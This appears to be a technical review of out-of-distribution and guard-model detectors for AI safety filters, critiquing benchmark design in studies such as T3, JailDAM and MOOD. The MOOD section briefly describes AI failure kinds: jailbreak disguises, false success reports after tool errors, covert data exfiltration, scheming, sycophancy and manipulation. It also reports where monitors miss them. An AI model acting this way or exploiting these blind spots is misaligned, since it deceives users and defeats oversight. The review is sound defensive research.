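In these four benchmarks, the anomalies usually come from the same collection as the normal texts. Tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection often take unfamiliar texts from another dataset. Baran and colleagues tested both kinds of unfamiliar text, using news headlines as the familiar texts. The table lists their best detector's AUROCs and adds the recall each would imply at a 1% false positive rate if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar texts were normally distributed with equal spread.

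| Unfamiliar texts | AUROC | Implied recall at 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines on other subjects (near OOD) | 0.801 | 13% |
| Film and business reviews (far OOD) | 0.964 to 0.998 | 59% to 96% |
| Other languages | 0.996 | 92% |

Under this assumption, the detector would miss nearly nine in ten of the unfamiliar headlines. Reviews differ from headlines in length, punctuation and purpose as well as subject, so they give a detector more signals than a headline on a new subject does.

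Texts from one collection can still be easy to separate, because differences in content matter more than a shared source. In AD-NLP, DATE scored 0.999 when the normal texts were Project Gutenberg's CIA publications, but only 0.533 when they came from its Canada category.

A safety filter can face inputs far from ordinary English requests, such as a prompt encoded as a jumble of letters and digits, and inputs much closer to them, such as a new kind of fraud written as a polite business question. A high score at telling one dataset from another is little reason to expect a detector to notice the fraud.

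### From benchmark to input filter

Given these results, a nearest-neighbour method on a strong embedding is a sensible starting point, and a more complicated detector is worth using only if it performs better. Since DATE performed best on the spam tests, a developer who expects attacks with odd spelling or telltale words should also try a method that examines individual tokens. The benchmarks are only a partial guide, however, because they differ from a filter's task in at least three ways.

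Most of the texts in these benchmarks are news, reviews, reference articles and other writing by people who weren't trying to evade anything. Spam is the main exception, since the misspelled painkiller advertisement looks designed to get past an email filter. But the spammers wrote their messages before anyone ran these detectors on them, so they couldn't revise a message after a detector flagged it, as someone attacking a live chatbot could. Tests on jailbreaks and other harmful prompts come closer to a safety filter's task.

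The normal texts are also narrower than a general chatbot's traffic, which may include recipe requests, legal questions and code. In Text-ADBench, a test with 19 newsgroups as normal and advertisements from a twentieth as anomalies was among the hardest, with a best AUROC of 0.746. On Reuters articles, where only two categories count as normal, the best was 0.992. This suggests that more varied normal texts make detection harder, but variety isn't the only cause, since MCA² reached 0.966 on a different news collection with many categories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NLP-ADBench doesn't cover streaming text and may not reflect anomalies in multilingual text.

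TAD-Bench uses AUROC, while the other three benchmarks and the MCA² study use both AUROC and AUPRC. Neither measure gives the recall at a false positive rate that a service could tolerate. AUPRC results are also hard to apply to live traffic because they depend on the share of anomalies, which ranges from 12% to 62.5% in Text-ADBench's test sets. A detector that scores texts at random has an AUPRC equal to that share. On full-length film reviews, the highest average AUPRC for any embedding was 0.670, barely above the 0.625 expected by chance.

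Some of the test sets are also too small to measure very low false positive rates. With about 1,355 legitimate text messages, a rate of 0.1% is one or two false alarms, so a single odd message could nearly double or halve the estimate. The Yelp test in NLP-ADBench has about 90,000 normal reviews, where the same rate would mean about 90 false alarms. That is enough for a useful estimate, but the estimate applies only to positive restaurant reviews.

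## Do detectors tested on harmful prompts recognise harm or only a different dataset?

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 (Trust The Typical), an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, from safe prompts alone. It had near-perfect scores on several kinds of harmful text, and they conclude that harmful content leaves a consistent geometric trace in text embeddings. But in most of their tests, the harmful texts came from one collection and the safe texts from another, so a detector that only distinguished between the collections could have achieved many of the same scores.

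### How T3 scores a prompt

According to the paper's main text, the roughly 40,000 reference prompts come from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are public collections of instructions for training chatbots. An appendix lists a fourth source, hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose between pairs of chatbot answers.

T3 embeds each prompt with three models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales every vector to the same length. For each model, it then computes four features that describe the prompt's surroundings, based on spheres around the prompts. The sphere around a reference prompt extends to its *k*th nearest reference prompt, and the sphere around a new prompt extends to its *k*th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test batch.

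| Feature | Value for a new prompt | Depends on the rest of the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in any reference prompt's neighbourhood, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | The number of reference neighbourhoods that contain the prompt, divided by *k* times the number of reference prompts | No |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts that lie in the new prompt's neighbourhood | Yes |
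| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's neighbourhood contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | Yes |

T3's "precision" and "recall" are not the usual measures of a filter's success, despite the names.

With three embedding models, each prompt has 12 numbers. Ganguly and colleagues split the reference set into halves to compute these numbers for safe text, then fit a density model to them. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the numbers as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine. A new prompt gets a high score if its 12 numbers are unusual for a safe prompt. The method doesn't need a large reference set, since AUROC was already about 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts.

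Ganguly and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the features can reveal when new prompts come from a different distribution. The proofs hold for any different distribution, whether harmless tweets or attacks, so experiments are needed to show whether T3 detects harm.

### Offensive tweets and plain requests

The table shows AUROC on seven of the benchmarks. The T3 results are for the version with the support vector machine. The Mahalanobis and kNN detectors use only safe prompts as their reference set, and DuoGuard is a small guard model trained on labelled examples. The last column gives T3's published FPR@95.

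| Harmful texts | Mahalanobis | kNN | DuoGuard | T3 | T3's FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval: offensive tweets | 0.726 | 0.803 | 0.827 | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson: hateful and offensive tweets | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.895 | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench: plain harmful instructions | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.824 | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench: harmful requests, some with added context | 0.415 | 0.560 | 0.801 | 0.810 | 58.5% |
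| MaliciousInstruct: malicious instructions | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.775 | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails: questions on harmful subjects | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest: short questions from a test for excessive refusals | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.842 | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 is excellent on tweets and not much better than chance on XSTest. DuoGuard's AUROC varies far less, from 0.775 to 0.895. We would expect this pattern if T3 depended on how different a text looks from a chatbot instruction, because a tweet looks very different and a harmful question can look much like a harmless one. DuoGuard did no worse on XSTest than on OffensEval, which suggests that T3's lower scores are not due to subtler kinds of harm in those benchmarks.

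On MaliciousInstruct, Mahalanobis distance, a simple distance score, had an AUROC of 0.224, so in about 78% of pairs the malicious instruction was scored as more typical than the safe prompt. Nine of the 12 baseline OOD detectors scored below 0.5 on this benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues treat these results as failures of the older methods, but the results are also evidence against the premise that harmful prompts must be atypical, at least in the embeddings these methods used. The safe prompts cover many subjects and styles, so a short, plainly worded request for something illegal may well be closer to the centre of the reference set than a harmless request about an obscure topic.

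Reversing the score would help on MaliciousInstruct but worsen detection on the tweets, where Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.5. A developer who didn't know which kind of harmful text to expect couldn't tell whether to reverse it.

Some of T3's lead over guard models on the tweets comes from how they were compared. Llama Guard 3 normally outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves almost no choice of threshold, and its FPR@95 on OffensEval was 100%. When Ganguly and colleagues used the probability behind the verdict instead, the FPR@95 fell to 70%. Guard models are also trained to stop dangerous requests, so letting a rude tweet through may be correct. Perspective API, a commercial service designed to score toxicity, is a better comparison. It scored slightly higher than T3 on a set of online comments, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.968, although T3 did better on the tweets.

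### Missed attacks or false alarms?

The paper defines FPR@95 in the usual way for a safety filter, as the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. The published numbers better fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it passes 95% of the safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, T3's FPR@95 was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In a test with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, the two versions of T3 had rates of 22.17% and 25.17%, which match 133 and 151 out of 600 but no whole numbers out of 1,500.

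The F1 scores in the second test also suggest that the calculation counted the safe prompts as the positive class. F1 combines precision and recall, and several weak baselines had a best F1 of exactly 0.8333. A detector that labels all 2,100 prompts positive gets this score if the 1,500 safe prompts are the positive class, but would get 0.444 if the 600 toxic prompts were.

The published "false positive rates" are therefore probably miss rates. If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive tweets and 58.5% of the HarmBench requests at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the safe prompts. The difference between the benchmarks is just as large under either definition. But the paper's claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives would mean fewer missed attacks, and every detector would have a false alarm rate of 5% because the thresholds were set to produce that rate.

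### Which safe texts were in the test?

For each of the main benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from the benchmark and the safe ones from their own instruction collections. The OffensEval test therefore compares offensive tweets with harmless instructions. It included no harmless tweets, such as a complaint about a late bus, which would have shown whether T3 was responding to the offence or to the format. The test cannot distinguish these two explanations, so the claim that T3 relied on the format is only an inference from the test's design.

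The tests on specialised subjects have the same gap. T3 had an AUROC of 0.995 on prompts that violated policies about computer code and 0.998 on those about human resources, but the safe prompts again came from the general instruction collections. A test of whether T3 recognises a malicious request about hiring would also need ordinary human resources questions, such as one about parental leave.

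The multilingual tests compared safe prompts from OpenAssistant with up to 800 harmful prompts per language from each of two benchmarks, RTP-LX and XSafety. T3's AUROC on RTP-LX was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to a trace of harm that doesn't depend on language. Unfamiliar languages can't fully explain the result, because T3 did just as well on the English prompts. But the prompts in every language came from the same benchmark and may share a style that differs from OpenAssistant's. Without a test on harmless texts in the same languages and style, the result doesn't establish that T3 recognised harm. Feng and colleagues' distance-based detector flagged nearly all of their harmless Swahili conversations, which shows why this control matters.

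Some of the paper's other tests are fairer, and the best of them uses OR-Bench, which has safe prompts that chatbots tend to refuse and a separate set of toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of the safe prompts as the reference set, then tested how well T3 could tell another 1,500 from 600 toxic prompts. Its AUROC was 0.934. This is good evidence that T3 can do more than tell tweets from instructions, although the safe and toxic prompts came from different subsets of the benchmark and could still differ in style. DuoGuard scored 0.931 without being fitted to OR-Bench's safe prompts for this test.

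Ganguly and colleagues also tested the methods on hh-rlhf, using the answers people preferred as the safe texts and the rejected answers as the harmful ones. Every method, including T3 and the guard models, had an AUROC of about 0.5. They explain that some preferred answers contain lists of profanities and that the two answers in a pair are often nearly identical. The labels are also a poor guide to harm, since a rejected answer is only the one that people liked less. The test therefore controls well for the source of the texts but is a weak measure of whether a method recognises harm. The appendices also list hh-rlhf among the sources of T3's safe prompts, which raises a question about the main results.

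A third test used HILL, an attack that disguises a harmful request as a student's question. T3 detected the disguised requests with an AUROC of 0.98. The safe prompts came from Dolly and were not written in HILL's style, so T3 may have recognised the unusual phrasing rather than the harm. If so, it would also flag a real chemistry student who wrote that way. Applying the same disguise to harmless requests would show whether it does. The miss rate is also uncertain because the test used only 46 attacks, and two misses are compatible with a true rate of more than 10%.

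WildGuardMix could have provided a control, because it labels separately whether a prompt is harmful and whether it is adversarial, meaning written in the style of an attack. But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it had either label, so flagging a harmless prompt in an adversarial style would count as a success for T3, although it would be a false alarm for a safety filter. They took the safe half of the test from their instruction collections. Even so, T3's AUROC on the human-labelled prompts was 0.888, lower than on the tweets.

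### A score that depends on the other prompts

Two of T3's four features, recall and coverage, depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. A benchmark supplies many similar texts at once, which may make them easier to detect than if they arrived one at a time.

Suppose *k* is 5 and a batch contains thousands of tweets. One tweet's fifth nearest neighbour in the batch is another tweet at a distance of 0.4, and the nearest reference prompt is at 0.7. The tweet's neighbourhood contains no reference prompts, so its recall and coverage are both zero and it looks unusual. If the same tweet were in a batch with 31 ordinary requests, and the reference set stayed the same, its fifth nearest neighbour in the batch might be at 0.9. Its neighbourhood would then include some reference prompts, so its coverage would rise to 1 and it would look more like safe text.

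Recall also depends on batch size. Ganguly and colleagues prove that its expected value for a prompt from the reference distribution is *k* divided by the number of prompts in the batch. When *k* is 5, that is 0.00025 in a batch of 20,000 and about 0.16 in a batch of 32. A density model fitted to values from large batches could therefore misjudge ordinary prompts in small ones.

Removing these two features lowered T3's AUROC on four benchmarks from about 0.997 or higher to between 0.949 and 0.967. The published FPR@95 rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. T3 still separated the texts well using only precision and density, so the batch effect doesn't explain all of the separation, but the very low error rates depended on it.

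The batch may also explain why T3 did better than kNN on AdvBench, with an AUROC of 0.958 against 0.425. Fomin found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench form a tight cluster in a language model's internal activations. If AdvBench's prompts also lie close together in T3's embeddings, each prompt's neighbourhood would extend only to other AdvBench prompts and contain no safe ones. This explanation is an inference, and running AdvBench again without recall and coverage would test it. On a live service, a harmful request would usually arrive without hundreds of similar requests around it.

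Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, where it checked partly written answers in batches of 32. Checking every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The method is therefore fast, but these figures don't measure its accuracy when most of a small batch is ordinary text.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested a classifier with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which keeps each dataset in turn out of training and uses it only for testing. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on these unseen datasets. But on the official test sets, which six of the datasets have, its AUROC was 0.997, because the test prompts came from sources also used in training.

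The loss in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On a collection of prompt injections known by its publisher's username, jayavibhav, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the whole collection was left out of training. On another collection, SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The loss a developer saw in practice could therefore have depended on which dataset the service's traffic most resembled.

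The gap was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so it isn't limited to datasets with only one kind. Fomin found a possible reason by examining 50 of the most heavily weighted features in a version of the classifier that uses more interpretable features. For 14 of them, leaving out one of the datasets cut the feature's weight by more than half or reversed its sign. One feature appeared to indicate an attack because it fired much more often on malicious prompts, but its weight depended largely on the jayavibhav dataset, falling to 3% of its original value when that dataset was left out.

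Removing information that identifies the dataset did not close the gap. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, and average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effects on individual datasets were much larger. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Some of the directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify an attack. Six other standard remedies failed too.

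All of these were supervised classifiers, trained on labelled malicious and harmless prompts. T3 isn't trained on any malicious examples, so it can't learn that a certain dataset is malicious. Fomin's results show how recognisable datasets are, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that T3 relies on which dataset a prompt comes from. Even in ordinary text embeddings, prompts from the same dataset were more similar on average than prompts from different ones (0.635 against 0.545). An OOD detector fitted to a few safe collections is designed to respond to this difference, whereas a supervised classifier may or may not use it.

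Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation would also need to change for T3, by leaving out safe collections instead of harmful ones. T3's reference set contains no harmful benchmarks, so leaving one out changes nothing. Researchers could fit T3 to Alpaca and OpenAssistant and then count how many of Dolly's harmless prompts it flags. In the main tests, the safe prompts came from the same collections as the reference set, which is the easiest case for avoiding false alarms.

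### Harmless images from an unfamiliar field

JailDAM, a detector that Nian and colleagues introduced in 2025 for models that accept images as well as text, learns to reconstruct the embeddings of harmless inputs and flags anything it reconstructs badly. In its original test, the harmless examples came from the same collection as the training data, while the attacks came from three other collections. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) repeated the test with added harmless inputs from collections absent from JailDAM's training data, including questions about medical scans.

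| Harmless test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training collection | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| With unseen collections added | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

JailDAM caught nearly as many attacks as before, but about 43% of the inputs it flagged were now harmless. That share depends partly on the mix of harmless and harmful inputs in the test, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix, also got worse, falling by more than 0.2.

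Much simpler detectors also did well on the original test. Mahalanobis distance, fitted to only 414 harmless examples, had an AUROC of 0.994 when it used the internal vectors of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The study concludes that a test with a single harmless dataset may not reflect real use. T3's tests used several harmless collections, but the same concern applies because its reference set included examples from all of them.

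The study's remedy is to compare an input with malicious examples as well as harmless ones:

score(x) = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

Suppose a question about a chest scan is 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 14 from the nearest malicious one. A detector that uses only the first distance might flag it. The contrastive score subtracts the second distance from the first, which gives −5, so the question passes. An attack that is also 9 units from the nearest harmless group but only 3 from the nearest malicious one scores 6 and is flagged. The score therefore reflects which group an unfamiliar input resembles more.

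Adding malicious examples to JailDAM in this way raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on a harder test that included a kind of attack absent from training. Most of the improvement came from catching more attacks, as recall rose from 70.6% to 93.4% while the false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. The study's own detectors use the vision-language model's internal vectors instead of general-purpose embeddings. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis distance detector had an AUROC of 0.986 and a false positive rate of 15.2%. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.977 and a false positive rate of 10.1%, though this varied considerably between runs.

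Fomin's results give the remedy some independent support. One of his baselines compares an input's Mahalanobis distance to a malicious average with its distance to a harmless one. When the training data contained no Enron emails, this baseline's false positive rate on them was about 10 percentage points lower than the trained classifier's. But on a dataset of mostly instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, its accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 63.1% for the classifier. A contrastive score can reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text and still miss attacks that don't resemble the malicious examples.

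Unlike T3, a contrastive score also needs examples of attacks. Both of the study's detectors failed on attacks spread over several messages until the researchers added five to ten examples of them to the training data. Learning from so few examples is useful, but someone has to notice a new kind of attack before a detector can be trained on it.

The detectors may also be recognising datasets rather than harm. Before measuring distances, they pass the vectors through a small neural network trained to place inputs from the same dataset close together and inputs from different datasets far apart. This improved detection in the study's tests, but it also makes the vectors reflect the dataset more strongly, so it is especially important to test the detectors on harmless datasets that were not used in training.

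### A matched test

A fair test would use harmful and harmless texts that are alike in source, style, length and language. This would be easy for tweets, because OffensEval includes some that its annotators labelled as not offensive. Researchers could add those to the test and make three comparisons instead of one. The table shows the AUROC we would expect from two imaginary detectors, one that recognises tweets perfectly but can't recognise offence, and one that does the opposite.

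| Comparison | Recognises only tweets | Recognises only offence |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets against harmless instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Offensive tweets against harmless tweets | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Harmless tweets against harmless instructions | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ganguly and colleagues' test on OffensEval used the first comparison, in which the two detectors score the same. A real detector would probably fall between them, and the other two comparisons would show where.

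If the harmful prompts are machine translations from English, the harmless ones should be too, since a detector might otherwise learn to recognise translations. If an attack rewrites requests as student questions or encodes them in Base64, researchers should do the same to harmless requests. Comparing texts within narrow ranges of length is better than matching only the average length, which can be the same for two groups even if one contains both very short and very long texts.

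Before testing any detector, researchers can check the matching by training a simple classifier to separate the two groups using only length, punctuation and formatting. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the groups still differ in ways unrelated to harm. Fomin recommends a related check of how easily a classifier can identify the dataset each prompt came from.

The groups should usually be free to differ in subject, because the subject can be a legitimate sign of harm. A harder test would match the subject as well. SGXSTest, which the vision-language study used to choose which layers of a model to read, pairs harmless and malicious prompts that are almost identical in meaning. An invented example is "How do I open my car if I've lost the key?" and "How do I open my neighbour's car without the key?" A detector that usually gives the malicious prompt the higher score must be responding to something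 close to intent. A typical distance-based detector would probably do badly here, since both questions are ordinary English and nearly the same distance from any reference set.

For a method like T3, researchers should also score each harmful prompt in a batch of ordinary ones, using the batch size the service would use. They should set the threshold in advance using only safe prompts, then report recall and the false positive rate separately for each source. The test should include harmless text from at least one source missing from the reference set, as the equivalent of the medical scans.

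Matching removes some information that a filter could legitimately use. If nearly everyone who sends Base64 to a cookery assistant is attacking it, the encoding is a useful warning even though it isn't itself harmful. A detector that fails a matched test might therefore still help on that service. But its success would depend on how rarely harmless users write the same way, which a benchmark of attacks and ordinary instructions doesn't measure.

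## Does adding an out-of-distribution detector improve a safety classifier?

On the MOOD benchmark (Feng et al., May 2026), adding out-of-distribution detectors to a guard model improved recall modestly and unevenly. The guard model caught an average of 38.8% of unsafe conversations alone and 45.7% with two detectors. The largest gain was on jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, while recall on insecure code stayed below 2%. The combination also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

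### A guard model with known gaps

Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models so that they would know which failures were unfamiliar. They kept seven kinds out of the training data for testing:

- **Jailbreaks:** harmful requests hidden in a simple code, surrounded by irrelevant text or set in a make-believe scene.
- **Function-calling deception with missing tools:** the assistant misuses or misreports external functions. In one example, a function returns an error and the assistant announces that it has created the user's playlist.
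- **Hidden function calls:** the assistant secretly does something else, such as emailing out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime.
- **Insecure code:** the user asks for code and gets a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant writes out a plan to harm the user, then gives friendly advice that carries it out.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly, for instance for asking whether to skip a check on spark plugs.
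- **Controlling:** the assistant nudges the user towards harmful or compromising behaviour.

Feng and colleagues then audited the test sets by writing rules that described what made each one unusual and having a language model judge whether conversations met them. At least 92.8% of each test set did, compared with 0.3% to 7.8% of the guard model's training data. They attributed most of the training-data matches to mistakes by the judge. The highest rate in the training data was for controlling conversations, which were also the unfamiliar failures that the guard model caught most often. If even a tenth of those matches were genuine, the guard model would have trained on several hundred examples of that failure.

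They also compared length and reading difficulty. Both overlapped heavily between the test and training data, so neither would make an unfamiliar conversation easy to identify. Format still could, because lists of functions and blocks of code look different from ordinary chat.

### Adding the two scores

The combined filter adds the detector's score to the guard model's:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

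The weight λ is needed because the detector's score and the guard model's logits have very different scales. Mahalanobis distances in these tests typically ran from 50 to 100, and the logits were much smaller. Feng and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate language model fine-tuned on safe conversations, and they computed distance from the guard model's own final-layer vectors. When they used both detectors, they normalised and averaged the two detectors' scores.

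The invented numbers below show how λ changes which conversations the filter flags. In each column, the threshold is just above the higher of the two harmless conversations' scores.

| Conversation | Guard logit | Distance | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, typical | −5 | 60 | −5 | 1 | 55 |
| Harmless, a little odd | −5 | 80 | −5 | 3 | 75 |
| Harmful, familiar kind | 3 | 60 | 3 (flagged) | 9 (flagged) | 63 |
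| Jailbreak, unfamiliar kind | −5 | 98 | −5 | 4.8 (flagged) | 93 (flagged) |

The filter misses the jailbreak when distance has no weight. With a weight of 1, differences in distance outweigh the guard model's output, and the filter misses the familiar harmful conversation instead.

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, resetting the threshold for each value to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. In the example, λ would be just under 0.4. The method needs no unfamiliar examples, so they didn't use the seven test sets to choose λ.

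Recent work on images supports this caution. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to unfamiliar images, then tested them either on more images from the same dataset or on a dataset left out of the fitting. For a linear detector that used all of an image classifier's features, AUROC averaged 0.989 in the first test and 0.917 in the second across 11 classifiers trained on ImageNet. For classifiers trained on the smaller CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset led to no such drop. If this result carries over to text, a developer could probably set λ using one known kind of failure and still get a fair test on the others.

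### Which failures the detectors caught

The table gives recall for the guard model that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The last row is an average over only the unfamiliar sets, calculated from the published figures.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
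| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

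The published averages include the familiar conversations, so they overstate how well every method detects unfamiliar failures. Without those conversations, the gain from using both detectors is slightly larger, at about eight points, but the filter still misses three in five unfamiliar failures. Almost all of the gain comes from four sets on which the guard model was already fairly useful. On hidden function calls, using both detectors was worse than using distance alone, perhaps because averaging in the perplexity score weakened the signal.

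Feng and colleagues say perplexity worked on sycophancy because the lavish flattery makes many of a reply's tokens improbable. In the function-calling sets, only a few tokens were improbable, and averaging hid them.

For distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the vectors of a larger guard model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations did too, so distance could add little, while insecure code and the function-calling sets lay far from the line. They conclude that distance helps most on the sets furthest from the line. That is true of relative gains, but any improvement on a recall of zero is infinite in relative terms. In percentage points, this model's recall rose by only 3.2 on insecure code, compared with 22.2 on jailbreaks, so most of the insecure code was evidently still within the threshold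 despite lying off the line.

The distance score also depended on which vector represented each conversation, and that choice may have favoured these test sets. Feng and colleagues tried vectors from both the guard model and the original Gemma model, using the last token, an average over tokens or the largest value in each coordinate. The guard model's last token gave the 44.8% in the table. The other five options gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely better than the guard model alone. This comparison used the same unfamiliar test sets as the main results, so if Feng and colleagues chose the last token because of it, they used OOD data to make that choice, even though they did not use it to set λ. They do give an independent reason for the choice, that the guard model learned to classify conversations from that token.

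Some of their other methods did worse. In one, they trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest score, hoping that the models' scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. Average recall fell to 37.1% because the scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model.

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a test in which simple classifiers based on word frequencies confidently labelled 72.2% of unfamiliar attacks harmless. If all five members of an ensemble made that mistake, their highest score would still be low. Mamba-130M, a small neural model, caught 97.5% of the attacks in the same test, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

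Feng and colleagues also measured a general instruction-following model's uncertainty about whether each conversation met a set of written principles. Used alone, this uncertainty score had an average recall of only 10.3%, but adding it to the guard model's score raised recall from 38.8% to 41.2%.

### Larger models and stricter thresholds

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with guard models of six sizes. The figures are averages over all eight test sets.

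| Base model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

With both detectors, the smallest Qwen model slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times larger. This makes the small system attractive to a developer, even though the perplexity score requires running a second small model. The smaller system was worse at catching familiar unsafe conversations (84.2% against 88.6%), and its lead on unfamiliar ones came mainly from those involving scheming. The result also didn't hold for Gemma, where the 2B model with both detectors did much worse than the 27B guard model alone.

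The detectors also didn't always help more in larger models. Adding both to Gemma 2 27B raised recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. They expect much larger production models to do better still. The Qwen results support this expectation, but the Gemma results don't.

The size of the gain also depends on how many false alarms a developer accepts. For Gemma 2 9B, at a false positive rate of 0.5% on familiar safe conversations, adding both detectors raised average recall from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding both raised it from 44.1% to 50.2%, and adding only the distance detector raised it to 56.3%. The guard model alone at a 2% false positive rate did nearly as well on average as the guard model with both detectors at 1%. Small differences between the detectors mean little here, because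 the results at 1% for distance and for both detectors are a point or two lower in the paper's appendix than in its main table.

### A detector or broader training data?

A developer might get a larger improvement by training the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the unfamiliar sets to the training data and testing on the seventh.

To test whether variety itself helps or whether some sets just resemble each other, as the two function-calling sets do, they also trained separate guard models, each with only one extra set. They counted a conversation as caught if any model that hadn't trained on that conversation's kind of failure flagged it. If one guard model trained on all six sets beats this group, it has learned something from the variety that it couldn't have learned from any single set. The table compares both approaches with the original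 guard model plus two detectors, all using Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Original guard with both detectors | Any of six guards, one extra set each | One guard, six extra sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
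| Missing tools | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden function calls, but elsewhere it made little difference or did worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone. Their comparison is somewhat harsh on the single guard model, which had to stay at a 1% false positive rate. The six separate guard models were each allowed 1%, so a group that flags whatever any member flags could wrongly flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

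On average, broader training beat the detectors by more than 12 points, partly because the two function-calling sets are similar. Without those sets, its lead falls to about four points, all from scheming and insecure code. The detectors did better on jailbreaks, the failure that matters most for a filter on user input. A developer could use both methods together, but this experiment tested broader training only on guard models without detectors.

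### Twenty Swahili conversations

The 1% false positive rate applied only to safe conversations like those in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar harmless text using safe conversations in Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the false positive rate rose to 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with distance, and 97.8% with both. Distance caught only 1.7 percentage points more unsafe conversations on average than perplexity, so a service with users in many languages might well prefer perplexity.

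Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference set. The false alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that the flagged conversations are harmless.

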